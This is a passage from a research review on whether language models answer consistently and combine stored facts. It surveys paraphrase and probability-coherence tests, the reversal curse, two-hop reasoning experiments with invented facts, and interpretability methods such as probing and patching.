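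In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models give the same answer when a prompt is paraphrased. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___" and "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___". For each fact they compared the model's answers across every pair of wordings, so a relation with eight wordings gives 28 comparisons per fact. The models could choose only from a list of plausible answers, which made the task easier.

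| Model | Correct (standard wording) | Same answer across a pair of wordings | Correct on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The last row is a rule, not a model. It is perfectly consistent but mostly wrong, so a consistency score means little without an accuracy score.

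*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compares RoBERTa models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion tokens and finds that both accuracy and consistency across paraphrases rose with each increase in training text. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extends the paraphrase test to 45 other languages and finds that models are much less consistent in them than in English. Some of that gap may come from translation errors, since the translations were machine-generated and people reviewed only 11 of the languages.

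### Newer models and probabilities

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, applied the checks to models that answer questions, including Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Gemma 2B. They built claims from databases of linked facts, joined them with "and" and "or", and compared each model's verdict on the combined claim with its verdicts on the parts. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, the models had poor consistency on complex claims. These models are small and now old.

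Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 much newer models, among them Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They left reasoning at each provider's default setting, so the test included models that reason in writing before they answer. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Four ranges combine into 14 different events, and they asked each question in a fresh session.

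The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A score of 0.199 means that making the 14 probabilities coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the average squared error of a forecast, so lower is better) between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate.

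Even GPT-OSS-120B was not fully coherent. In one of its worst cases, it gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two together, instead of their sum, 0.7833. Its incoherence score also rose when questions depended on one another more tightly. Adding questions about two stocks jointly to the questions about each alone raised the score by 0.0024, which is more than its whole score on the basic test. The increase was not just due to the larger number of questions, because Andrews and Sarkar found that the more tightly linked set still scored worse when they kept that number fixed.

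In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested individual rules of probability. Each of their 160 items had a text and three labels, such as "the conclusion follows", "it is contradicted" and "neither", exactly one of which applied. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. Judged by the probability of "yes" as its first word, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. It did much better on implication, the rule that if one label applies, the others do not. It broke this rule by more than 5 points in 14.5% of checks.

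Part of the incoherence came from how they extracted the probabilities, which affected the size and even the direction of the error. When they asked the same model to write out its probabilities, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10, and the average error in the sum fell from 0.293 to 0.122.

They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Its developer, TypeSafe, calls it a "System One" model trained for calibrated decisions. Jev missed by only 0.064 on the negation test. If "System 1" implied illogical, Jev should have missed by more than the other system.

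These results also bear on the claim that language models make the same errors as people. Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability, predicts that people's probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to about 1, but that their probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities add up to more than 1. Jev roughly fits this pattern, with probabilities for its three labels that add up to 1.14 on average. Qwen3.8-27B, judged by its first word, gave a statement and its opposite probabilities that were far from adding up to 1. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 0.71, an error in the opposite direction from people's. This is evidence against the claim, though it comes from one model and one way of extracting its answers.

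Reasoning models may now largely pass the simplest check, which is whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its opposite sum to 1. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, in which GPT-5's probabilities did so almost perfectly. But Andrews and Sarkar did not run the same model with its reasoning on and off, so their results cannot show how much of the difference between models comes from reasoning.

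### Neighbouring facts and changed contexts

Some researchers test whether a model keeps its answer when the context changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model correctly named the Brazilian mathematician Marcelo Viana as a former vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis after seeing other AI agents agree on that name.

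Xu and colleagues then tested whether knowledge of neighbouring facts, about eight per question, predicts which answers hold up under pressure. Their score multiplies the model's success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the neighbours. They compared the 35% of questions with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest, again using only questions the model had answered perfectly. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, lost 11.3 points on the high-scoring questions and 22.6 on the low-scoring ones. The version without the thinking mode lost 17.6 and 28.8, and Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. However, the score depends on answering the neighbouring questions correctly, so it may partly measure how much the model knows about a topic. A model that changes its answer because other agents disagree may also be deferring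 too readily without being illogical.

Wu and colleagues measure how little a model's answers shift after an irrelevant sentence is added, which avoids that second problem. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a correct answer had a steadier score than a wrong one about 82% of the time, averaged over 16 models. Repeating the same question gave 79%, and the models' own stated confidence gave 49%, no better than chance. On high-school statistics questions, the figure for the steadiness score was only 60%. Across 26 models, the newer ones were generally steadier on those questions.

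### How much comes from the test itself

Wording is the hardest explanation for inconsistency to rule out. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to their questions about stocks, and some of these notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by an order of magnitude. Naming the company also raised incoherence, as did telling the model to start from how often past returns had fallen in each range. Listing those frequencies for the model lowered it.

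Sensitivity to wording matters for the other checks because every negation also changes the wording. Li and colleagues had no separate paraphrase test, but they described the same event in two ways, as "not X" and as "Y or Z". Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negation, so sensitivity to wording may fully explain its negation errors. For Qwen3.8-27B the difference was 0.106, too small to account for its negation error of 0.293.

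Rare facts also raise the failure rate, since a model that hasn't learned a fact has to guess and may give a different answer each time. Elazar and colleagues separated the facts that BERT-large got right with at least one wording from those it got right with none. Its answers matched in 65.2% of comparisons in the first group and 48.1% in the second. Missing knowledge therefore explains part of the inconsistency, but answers still disagreed in about a third of comparisons on facts the model could produce.

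Random sampling explains little of the inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging the attempts made it only slightly more coherent. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B some questions more than once and found that chance variation would produce an error of about 0.006, a tiny fraction of the error they measured.

Then there are tests whose own logic is open to argument:

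- Ghosh and colleagues made "negations" by putting a wrong object into a claim, as if "Oslo is in Sweden" were the opposite of "Oslo is in Norway". Both could be false, so a model that rejects both has not contradicted itself.
- Different answers may all be right. A model that names Albania in one wording and Bulgaria in another as a country bordering Greece is correct twice, which is why Elazar and colleagues left such relations out of their consistency score.
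- "Not a contradiction" is close to a double negative, and a model could misread it. Li and colleagues removed the labels of this kind, and Qwen3.8-27B's error went up, to 0.385.
- Philosophers disagree about what probability to give "if Oslo is in Sweden, Paris is in France", so any test with conditionals has to pick a side.

A low incoherence score can also mislead. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found them close to coherent when every question had the same format. Across formats, and between statements and their negations, a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy also trained models to be coherent, and the 7-billion-parameter model became almost fully coherent but nearly certain about most items. A model that gives every statement a probability of 0 or 1 can easily pass the negation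 check even when its answers are wrong.

### Why the same contradiction can have different causes

These checks show that inconsistency is common, varies about a hundredfold between current models on one test, and gets worse with unfamiliar facts, linked events and distracting context. They are poor at finding causes because all five candidate causes produce the same kind of inconsistent answers. A model may correctly answer who someone's mother is but not who that woman's child is (the reversal curse), or answer two factual questions correctly but miss a question that needs both facts. In either case, the wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never stored the link or couldn't use it.

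Ghosh and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar all put the relevant information in the prompt, so a failure to recall stored facts cannot fully explain the inconsistency. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, show this with a very easy problem. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, B also has priority, and the rule is to choose whoever has priority or, if no one does, the highest scorer. The tester then withdraws B's priority. B is still the right choice, but when the withdrawal left the answer unchanged in this way, ten open-weight models answered correctly only 46.7% of the time, or 74.5% when they wrote out brief reasoning first. When the withdrawal changed the answer, they were right 93.1% of the time. The models seem to have abandoned a conclusion because one reason for it was withdrawn, even though another reason still supported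 it.

Other results suggest that a model can be more coherent than its separate answers show. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished. The model could make the numbers agree, but had no reason to compute the other 13 when given only one question. This weakens the claim that networks need a separate symbolic program for consistency, at least for sets of questions this small. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained small classifiers to read probabilities from the hidden states of 12 models instead of using the models' answers. The typical adjustment needed to make those probabilities coherent was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so some of the coherence may come from them rather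 than from the models.

Dragonevskiy offers a reason why a model's answers might depend on context even if it has learned its training text perfectly. Suppose half the text comes from an author who asserts a statement and half from one who denies it, and each has a recognisable style. A perfect predictor will then give the statement a probability of, say, 0.6 in the first author's style and 0.4 in the second's. These probabilities predict the text correctly, but they are incoherent as beliefs about the world, because a user's choice of style is no evidence about the statement. A bettor could buy a ticket on the statement at 0.4, sell one at 0.6, and gain 0.2 for certain. More data would not fix this. However, the argument shows only that the training objective could cause such errors, and testing a finished model cannot show whether it did.

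Kassner and Schütze ran into the same limit. They suspected that BERT ignored "not" because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text, and had to train a new model to find out. They wrote an artificial corpus on 200 subjects with as many negative sentences as positive ones, in which "x is good" always went with "x is not bad". The new BERT completed about 90% of its training sentences correctly but only about 20% of the sentences it had to infer, so balancing the corpus was not enough. When they fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as true or false instead, it got every new sentence right.

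## Training experiments with invented facts

A pre-trained model's training text may already contain the answers to a tester's questions. Kassner and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested two published models, BERT and RoBERTa, on facts that can be stated in both directions. When asked which countries border each other, the better model gave answers that agreed in both directions 152 times and disagreed twice. It may have inferred that Ecuador borders Peru from the fact that Peru borders Ecuador, or its training text may have contained both facts. When the questions were about which of two countries is larger, the answers agreed 54 times and disagreed 99 times. One pair of answers made Brazil smaller than Russia and Russia smaller than Brazil. Wikipedia articles list a country's neighbours but seldom all the countries smaller than it, so the models were probably consistent where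 the training text stated a fact in both directions.

Invented facts ensure that a model has not already seen the answers in its earlier training data. The experimenter makes up people or things, writes training sentences about them, and leaves out some sentences that follow logically. If the model then supplies a missing sentence, it has either inferred it or found a shortcut in the experimenter's data. Failures are also easier to interpret, because the experimenter can check that the model recalls each premise.

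### Systematic generalisation

These experiments test for systematic generalisation, the ability to apply a learned rule to new items and combinations, not only to those resembling the training data. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought has this property throughout. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A mind that builds thoughts out of symbols automatically has both abilities, since the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. A neural network might learn both, but it might also learn only one. They concluded that networks cannot explain why people always have both abilities, unless the network is merely the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

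Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in 2018 by training networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks did very well on new commands that resembled the training examples. But when the training data included "walk twice" and "run twice", and "jump" only on its own, the networks almost never translated "jump twice" correctly.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of tiny made-up languages in which the words kept changing their meanings, so the network could do well only by working out each word from a few examples and combining it with the others. It became about as systematic as the people who took the same test, and it made some of the same mistakes. It still failed when the correct output was longer than any in training. The result shows that a network can be systematic, but this is less than Fodor and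 Pylyshyn asked for, because Lake and Baroni designed the training to produce this ability and training on ordinary text may not produce it.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to stored facts in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They call a model systematic if it can use a rule on any facts it knows, including facts that never served as examples of the rule in training.

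### Six rules, learned from scratch

Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on artificial facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. They built a separate corpus for each of six rules. Half of the 500 relations obeyed the rule, and half appeared only in random facts. The training text contained all the premises and 90% of the conclusions, so that BERT could learn the rule from examples. They then tested whether BERT could fill in the object in the remaining 10% of the conclusions.

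| Rule | Example | Precision on unseen conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle ⇔ Michelle married Barack | 98.40% |
| Equivalence | birds can fly ⇔ birds are able to fly | 98.28% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer ⇔ soccer thrills John | 87.21% |
| Implication | a dog is a mammal ⇒ a dog has hair | 80.53% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big ⇔ Jupiter is not small | 20.54% |
| Composition | leopards outrun sheep, sheep outrun snails ⇒ leopards outrun snails | 0.01% |

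Precision on the training facts was above 99.9% for every rule, so BERT had memorised the premises. On closer inspection, only two of the first four scores still look like successful deduction from stored facts.

In the symmetry corpus, BERT treated every relation as symmetric, including those that appeared only in random facts. Kassner and colleagues thought their own test was unfair, since the corpus contained no evidence against symmetry. They added relations in which the same entities often appeared on both sides but never in a mirrored pair. BERT memorised these counterexamples perfectly and still applied symmetry to 85.15% of the held-out cases. When they added similar counterexamples to the inversion corpus, precision fell from 87% to 17%. These results are examples of the over-broad rules listed earlier among the candidate causes. Kassner and colleagues suggest that people probably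 tend to assume a relation is not symmetric, because most English verbs describe relations that are not.

BERT's precision on negation rose to 91% when it had 125 attributes to learn instead of 1,000. It seems to have learned which words are opposites without learning what "not" means. For attributes with no opposite, it accepted both a statement and its negation in 38% of cases.

Longer training did not raise the near-zero score on composition, but a richer corpus did. In this corpus, things came in groups of ten interchangeable members. For example, every plane is faster than every car and every car is faster than every bike, so every plane is faster than every bike. Precision then peaked at 76%. Kassner and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a two-hop rule if the facts belong to a rich enough structure. However, 90% of the conclusions were in the training text, so BERT could instead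 have learned directly that planes are faster than bikes and filled in the few missing pairs without using the cars.

A related experiment used a shrunken BERT that had too little capacity for all its facts. It memorised about 80% of facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. It needed to see facts that fitted a pattern only once, but it lost about 20% of the exceptions. When the corpus repeated each exception ten times, BERT learned the exceptions perfectly, but its accuracy on the regular facts dropped to about 90%. In a network this small, learning some facts leaves less capacity for others.

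### High scores that depend on the wording

Yuan and colleagues used real facts and supplied the premises, so they tested only whether BERT can learn the rule. In their raven example, the model had to complete "A ___ can fly" with "raven". Before training on such items, BERT's first choice was right 13% of the time on one dataset and 27% on another. After training on thousands of them, it was right 99.7% and 100% of the time.

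Then they changed the test items but kept the logic the same. The figures below are for the first dataset and the model trained to predict only the missing answer.

| Test items | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.73% |
| Synonyms in the premises ("fowl" for "bird") | 64.66% |
| Premises paraphrased by one program | 50.96% |
| Premises paraphrased by another, with more varied sentence structure | 0.55% |

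The trained model did even worse with negation. When the sentence to complete became "A ___ cannot fly", it still answered "raven" almost every time. Its error rate was 99.7%, up from 18.6% before the training. It looks as if BERT had learned to copy a word from a certain position in the premises, which works perfectly as long as the sentences keep the same structure. A second version of the model, which labelled conclusions as true or false, lost only 10 to 24 points under the rewordings but got just 9% of the negated conclusions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

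The training also damaged what BERT already knew. Yuan and colleagues collected Wikipedia sentences, such as "firefox is a web ___", that used the same words as the test items but should not have been affected by the training. On these sentences, the model trained only to predict answers kept 6% of its earlier knowledge on one dataset and 41% on the other. Such a loss would be expected if facts share weights and interfere with one another, though a drop this large may also come from very narrow training. The paraphrase figures are probably somewhat too pessimistic, because programs wrote the paraphrases and the scoring accepted only one word per blank.

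### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order, such as "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space", can use it in the other, "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova". They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts are reversible.

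| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% reflects how hard it is to reproduce a whole description word for word. In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reversed fact even weakly. Larger models, other training settings and more data didn't help, and neither did replacing the descriptions with instructions. Llama models trained on instructions like "answer with Y when you see X" gave the right answer to X less than 7% of the time, compared with more than 80% when the instruction put X first.

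Berglund and colleagues also looked for the curse in real knowledge. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered 79% of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs, gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child. It named the child only 33% of the time, even though one success in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama models without that training showed the same gap.

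GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so it can apply the rule. It lacks a stored fact that it can retrieve starting from either A or B. People also find it harder to recall a sequence such as the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect in which recall in the reverse order is completely lost. The reversal curse is therefore evidence against the similar-errors reading, which holds that language models make the same mistakes as hurried people.

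Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few words to be very common and most to be rare. Because of it, the training text probably gives many facts about obscure people in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact. For the same amount of computing, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the standard way.

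The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which was trained to predict each next word, with GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks. GLM answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, and Llama got none right. Fill-in-the-blank training may also explain why Kassner's BERT seemed so good at symmetry. A model that has to fill in any missing word of "Barack married Michelle" will sometimes have to predict "Barack" from "Michelle", so a single sentence trains it in both directions.

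### Using a stored fact without writing it down

Even in the right direction, a model may be able to recite a fact but do nothing else with it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a small GPT-2-style network on them from scratch, using several wordings per person, until it could recall birth dates almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it to answer questions about up to half the people and tested it on the other half. Some questions required another step after recall, such as deciding whether a person was born in an even month or which of two people had the "luckier" major according to an invented ranking of 100 majors.

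| Question | People in fine-tuning | Immediate answer | Answer after writing out the stored fact | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 75.9% | 94.2% | 50.0% |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 95.3% | 99.5% | 50.0% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 53.9% | 99.6% | 50.5% |
| Luckier by how many places? | 50,000 | 1.1% | 98.4% | 1.0% |

A system that had the month and a rule for it would need only a few dozen examples, since there are only twelve months. The network needed tens of thousands, which suggests that it was slowly memorising something other than the rule. On the ranking of majors, a larger network was still close to guessing after 2.5 million training examples. Training with written steps barely improved the answers given without them. Allen-Zhu and Li also found networks that could state a full birth date but often failed to give the year alone, apparently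 because they could produce "1996" only after "October 2".

The gap between the immediate and the written answers shows how much writing a word or two can help. The written-reasoning reading also predicts that writing helps, but on that reading it does so by giving a model time to overrule a tempting but wrong intuition. A network trained only on invented facts has no intuition about a made-up person's birthday. Writing must help here because it moves the month from the weights into the input.

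The network could not give a person's first name, even when the question listed all six attributes, unless some attributes came before the name in the training biographies. GPT-4 had the same problem in 2023. It could produce the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible because it could write down the verse number, subtract one, and recall the verse with that number.

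### Combining two facts

Kassner's BERT failed completely on the composition rule, and much larger models fail on it too when both facts are new. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, sometimes with written steps. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

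Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. All four learned the separate facts and could mostly combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. When answering immediately, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the right city no higher probability than a city from another question. This is the two-hop curse, in which a model cannot combine two new facts it learned separately unless it writes down the intermediate step. The researchers tried storing the first facts in lower layers than the second ones and rewarding the network for representing the spouse, but both had almost no effect.

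Three other arrangements did work to some degree.

- When the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated chains, Llama 3 8B could often combine them without writing anything.
- When both facts were always in the same training document, accuracy was also above chance. But a model can then link Russ to Showing directly, so this need not be inference.
- When the first fact was invented and the second was one that the model already knew from pre-training, it answered about 20% of questions correctly.

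The last result is the most informative. The models learned, for example, that an invented woman named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen likes the programming language Scala best, and then had to say who created her favourite language. No document connects her with Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so a model that names him has combined two facts inside the network. Llama 3 8B recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the natural ones about 65% of the time. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered roughly 65% of the questions correctly, and it got about a third of the way to that figure. Balesni and colleagues say this shows that one of the two facts has to be natural, but they tested only chains in which the natural fact came second.

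Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities, together with many two-hop conclusions. They set aside 5% of the facts, which the network learned individually but never saw in a two-hop conclusion. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it could answer at most 9% of new two-hop questions, even about the other 95% of facts. After about fifty times as much training, it answered nearly all new questions about those 95% correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". Accuracy on two-hop questions about the facts set aside was still zero after 2 million steps, so the network had learned the rule only for facts that it had practised combining.

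Neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind changed this pattern. The ratio of two-hop conclusions to separate facts did change the speed of learning. With 18 conclusions for every fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished memorising the old ones.

In another experiment, the network learned attributes such as ages and had to identify the older of two entities. It succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The two lookups in a comparison can run in parallel, whereas the second lookup in a composition needs the result of the first. A standard transformer can therefore generalise systematically on one kind of two-fact inference and fail on another, so claims about what networks can or cannot deduce should specify the kind of inference.

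Zhang and colleagues narrowed the failure down further by varying the two hops separately. The third column below gives the results for their standard network, and the fourth for a "looped" network, which sends its input through the same layers twice.

| First fact practised in two-hop training? | Second fact practised? | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | learns to answer | 100% |
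| no | yes | improves late in training | 97% |
| yes | no | stays near chance | 97% |
| no | no | stays near chance | 84% |

Only the second fact matters. The model must have used it as a second step before, because otherwise the upper layers have no copy of it to look up. This could explain Balesni's results, although nobody has tested the connection. There is so much text about Scala that a model has probably had to reach Scala's creator indirectly before, whereas no text gave it practice in reaching Hay's birthplace.

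The looped network is strong evidence against the neural-versus-symbolic reading. It has no symbolic reasoner, yet it applied the two-hop rule to facts it had never practised combining. On sentences that Zhang and colleagues derived from Wikidata, a public database of facts, it answered 66% to 79% of the questions whose second fact was unpractised. So being a neural network does not rule out systematic reasoning. However, the systems people use are mostly standard transformers, and the benefits of loops may have limits. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines networks that share layers in this way and finds that, after prolonged training, the ability may not carry over to new facts as expected.

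### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund's and Balesni's models could use a fact in the prompt that they could not use from their weights. Lampinen and colleagues measured this difference directly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. When the prompt contained all the training documents about Berglund's invented celebrities, the model answered almost all the reversed questions correctly. The fine-tuned model answered almost none correctly because, whatever the question, it preferred a name that had been an answer during training.

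For comparisons between nonsense words, putting the documents in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names of Berglund's celebrities with nonsense, performance from the prompt fell considerably, so invented words can themselves make the task harder. On syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

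Their most realistic test used a real classification of animals and objects, disguised with made-up words, in 2,200 short articles. Here, fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals. If the articles say that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the model has another way to conclude that eagles are birds, by association if not by logic. As with Kassner's groups of ten, related facts are easier to reason from than isolated ones.

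Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model read the training documents, write out what followed from them, and add its conclusions to the training set. After fine-tuning on the enlarged set, Gemini reversed facts and completed syllogisms much better, often better than it did with the documents in its prompt. The original documents already implied these conclusions, but training had stored only what they stated explicitly. When the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model struggled to infer the rest, whichever method was used.

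It sometimes works better to train a model on facts than to put them in its prompt. Wang and colleagues built a comparison task in which the answer depended on finding two linking entities among thousands of facts. With the facts in their prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo scored at most 37.3%, against 33.3% for guessing. A small transformer trained for a long time on the same facts scored 99.3%. The two commercial models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But the result shows that enough training on the right mixture of data can teach a model to reason with facts as well as store them.

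### From small experiments to large models

A success in a small experiment is more likely to hold for large models than a failure is. If a transformer with eight layers can compare facts systematically, the architecture allows it, so a larger one should be able to learn it too. A failure may depend on the size of the network, the amount of data or how the experimenter taught the facts. Kassner and colleagues studied one rule per corpus with small versions of BERT, and say that their findings may not hold for training sets with millions of examples of each relation.

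Some failures do persist in larger models. Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse in every size of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li found it in networks they trained from scratch. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how strongly individual training documents affect a large model's answers. Documents with the facts in the same order as the question had far more influence than documents with the reverse order. Three methods with different weaknesses gave the same result, so the reversal curse is very unlikely to be an artefact of fine-tuning.

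The evidence for the two-hop curse is weaker, since the curse partly disappears when even one fact in the chain is natural. Fine-tuning on a few hundred invented people also differs from pre-training in several ways. In pre-training, a fact appears in many documents, next to related facts and in several orders, and using it helps the network predict other text. Balesni and colleagues caution both sides of the debate. They point out that a model that combines real facts may have read the answer in its training data, and that a model that fails to combine invented facts may have learned them in a way that no widely known fact is learned. The argument therefore also has to rely on tests with real facts, with and without written reasoning steps.

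Wang and colleagues' network learned to combine facts quickly when its training data contained many conclusions per fact. Balesni's models were trained on only one two-hop conclusion for each invented bridge entity. Nobody knows the ratio of conclusions to facts in ordinary text, but it is probably high for Scala or Tom Cruise and close to zero for most people who appear in one local newspaper article. If so, the same model could combine facts about famous things and fail on obscure ones, and the results of experiments with invented people would apply only to the obscure ones.

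## What is found inside the networks

The fine-tuned models recalled both facts but failed to combine them. A wrong answer alone does not show where the inference went wrong, but researchers can investigate further by reading every number a network computes, changing any of them partway through a forward pass, and running the remaining layers.

### Reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property from a model's hidden states. For example, a probe trained on the layer-20 vectors for thousands of true and false statements may learn to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers described earlier, which recovered nearly coherent probabilities from 12 models, were probes. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

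Other methods need no labelled examples. The logit lens feeds an intermediate state straight into the network's final output step, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which words would come out. Patchscopes inserts the state into a different prompt, which leads the same model to describe it. The prompt lists a few names, each with a short description (Syria as a Middle Eastern country, Leonardo DiCaprio as an actor), and ends with a placeholder, "x". The researcher replaces the state of "x" with the one being studied. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the inserted state encoded information about him.

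To learn whether information in a network affects its answer, researchers have to change that information. In patching, they copy a hidden state from one run or layer into another and check whether the answer changes. Attention knockout stops one token from drawing on another at chosen layers. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the hidden state to push the model's judgment one way. It is usually the average state for one group of inputs minus the average for another. These methods test causes, but a patch can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Also, when researchers try many layers and report the best one, the success rate is an upper limit.

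### Running out of layers

Completing "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" takes two hops, first to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 questions of this kind from Wikidata and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They removed questions that a model could guess from a fragment, such as when it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of *Imagine* is". For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own.

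Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity, Lennon, at the word "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, almost always from the early layers. The answer, Yoko Ono, appeared in higher layers, at the last word of the prompt. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer at layer 13 or 14. Attention knockout and two other checks detected information passing between the two words in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

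This order suggests why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. If the network stores Lennon's marriage only in its earlier layers, those layers have already run by the time a representation of "Lennon" has formed. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the rest of the network again so that the earlier layers could use the bridge. At least one version of the patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

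That is good evidence that the second fact was somewhere in the network, but weaker evidence that lateness was the usual problem. The researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and they say back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. In only four of the six models did the bridge form later in failed questions than in successful ones. It formed slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

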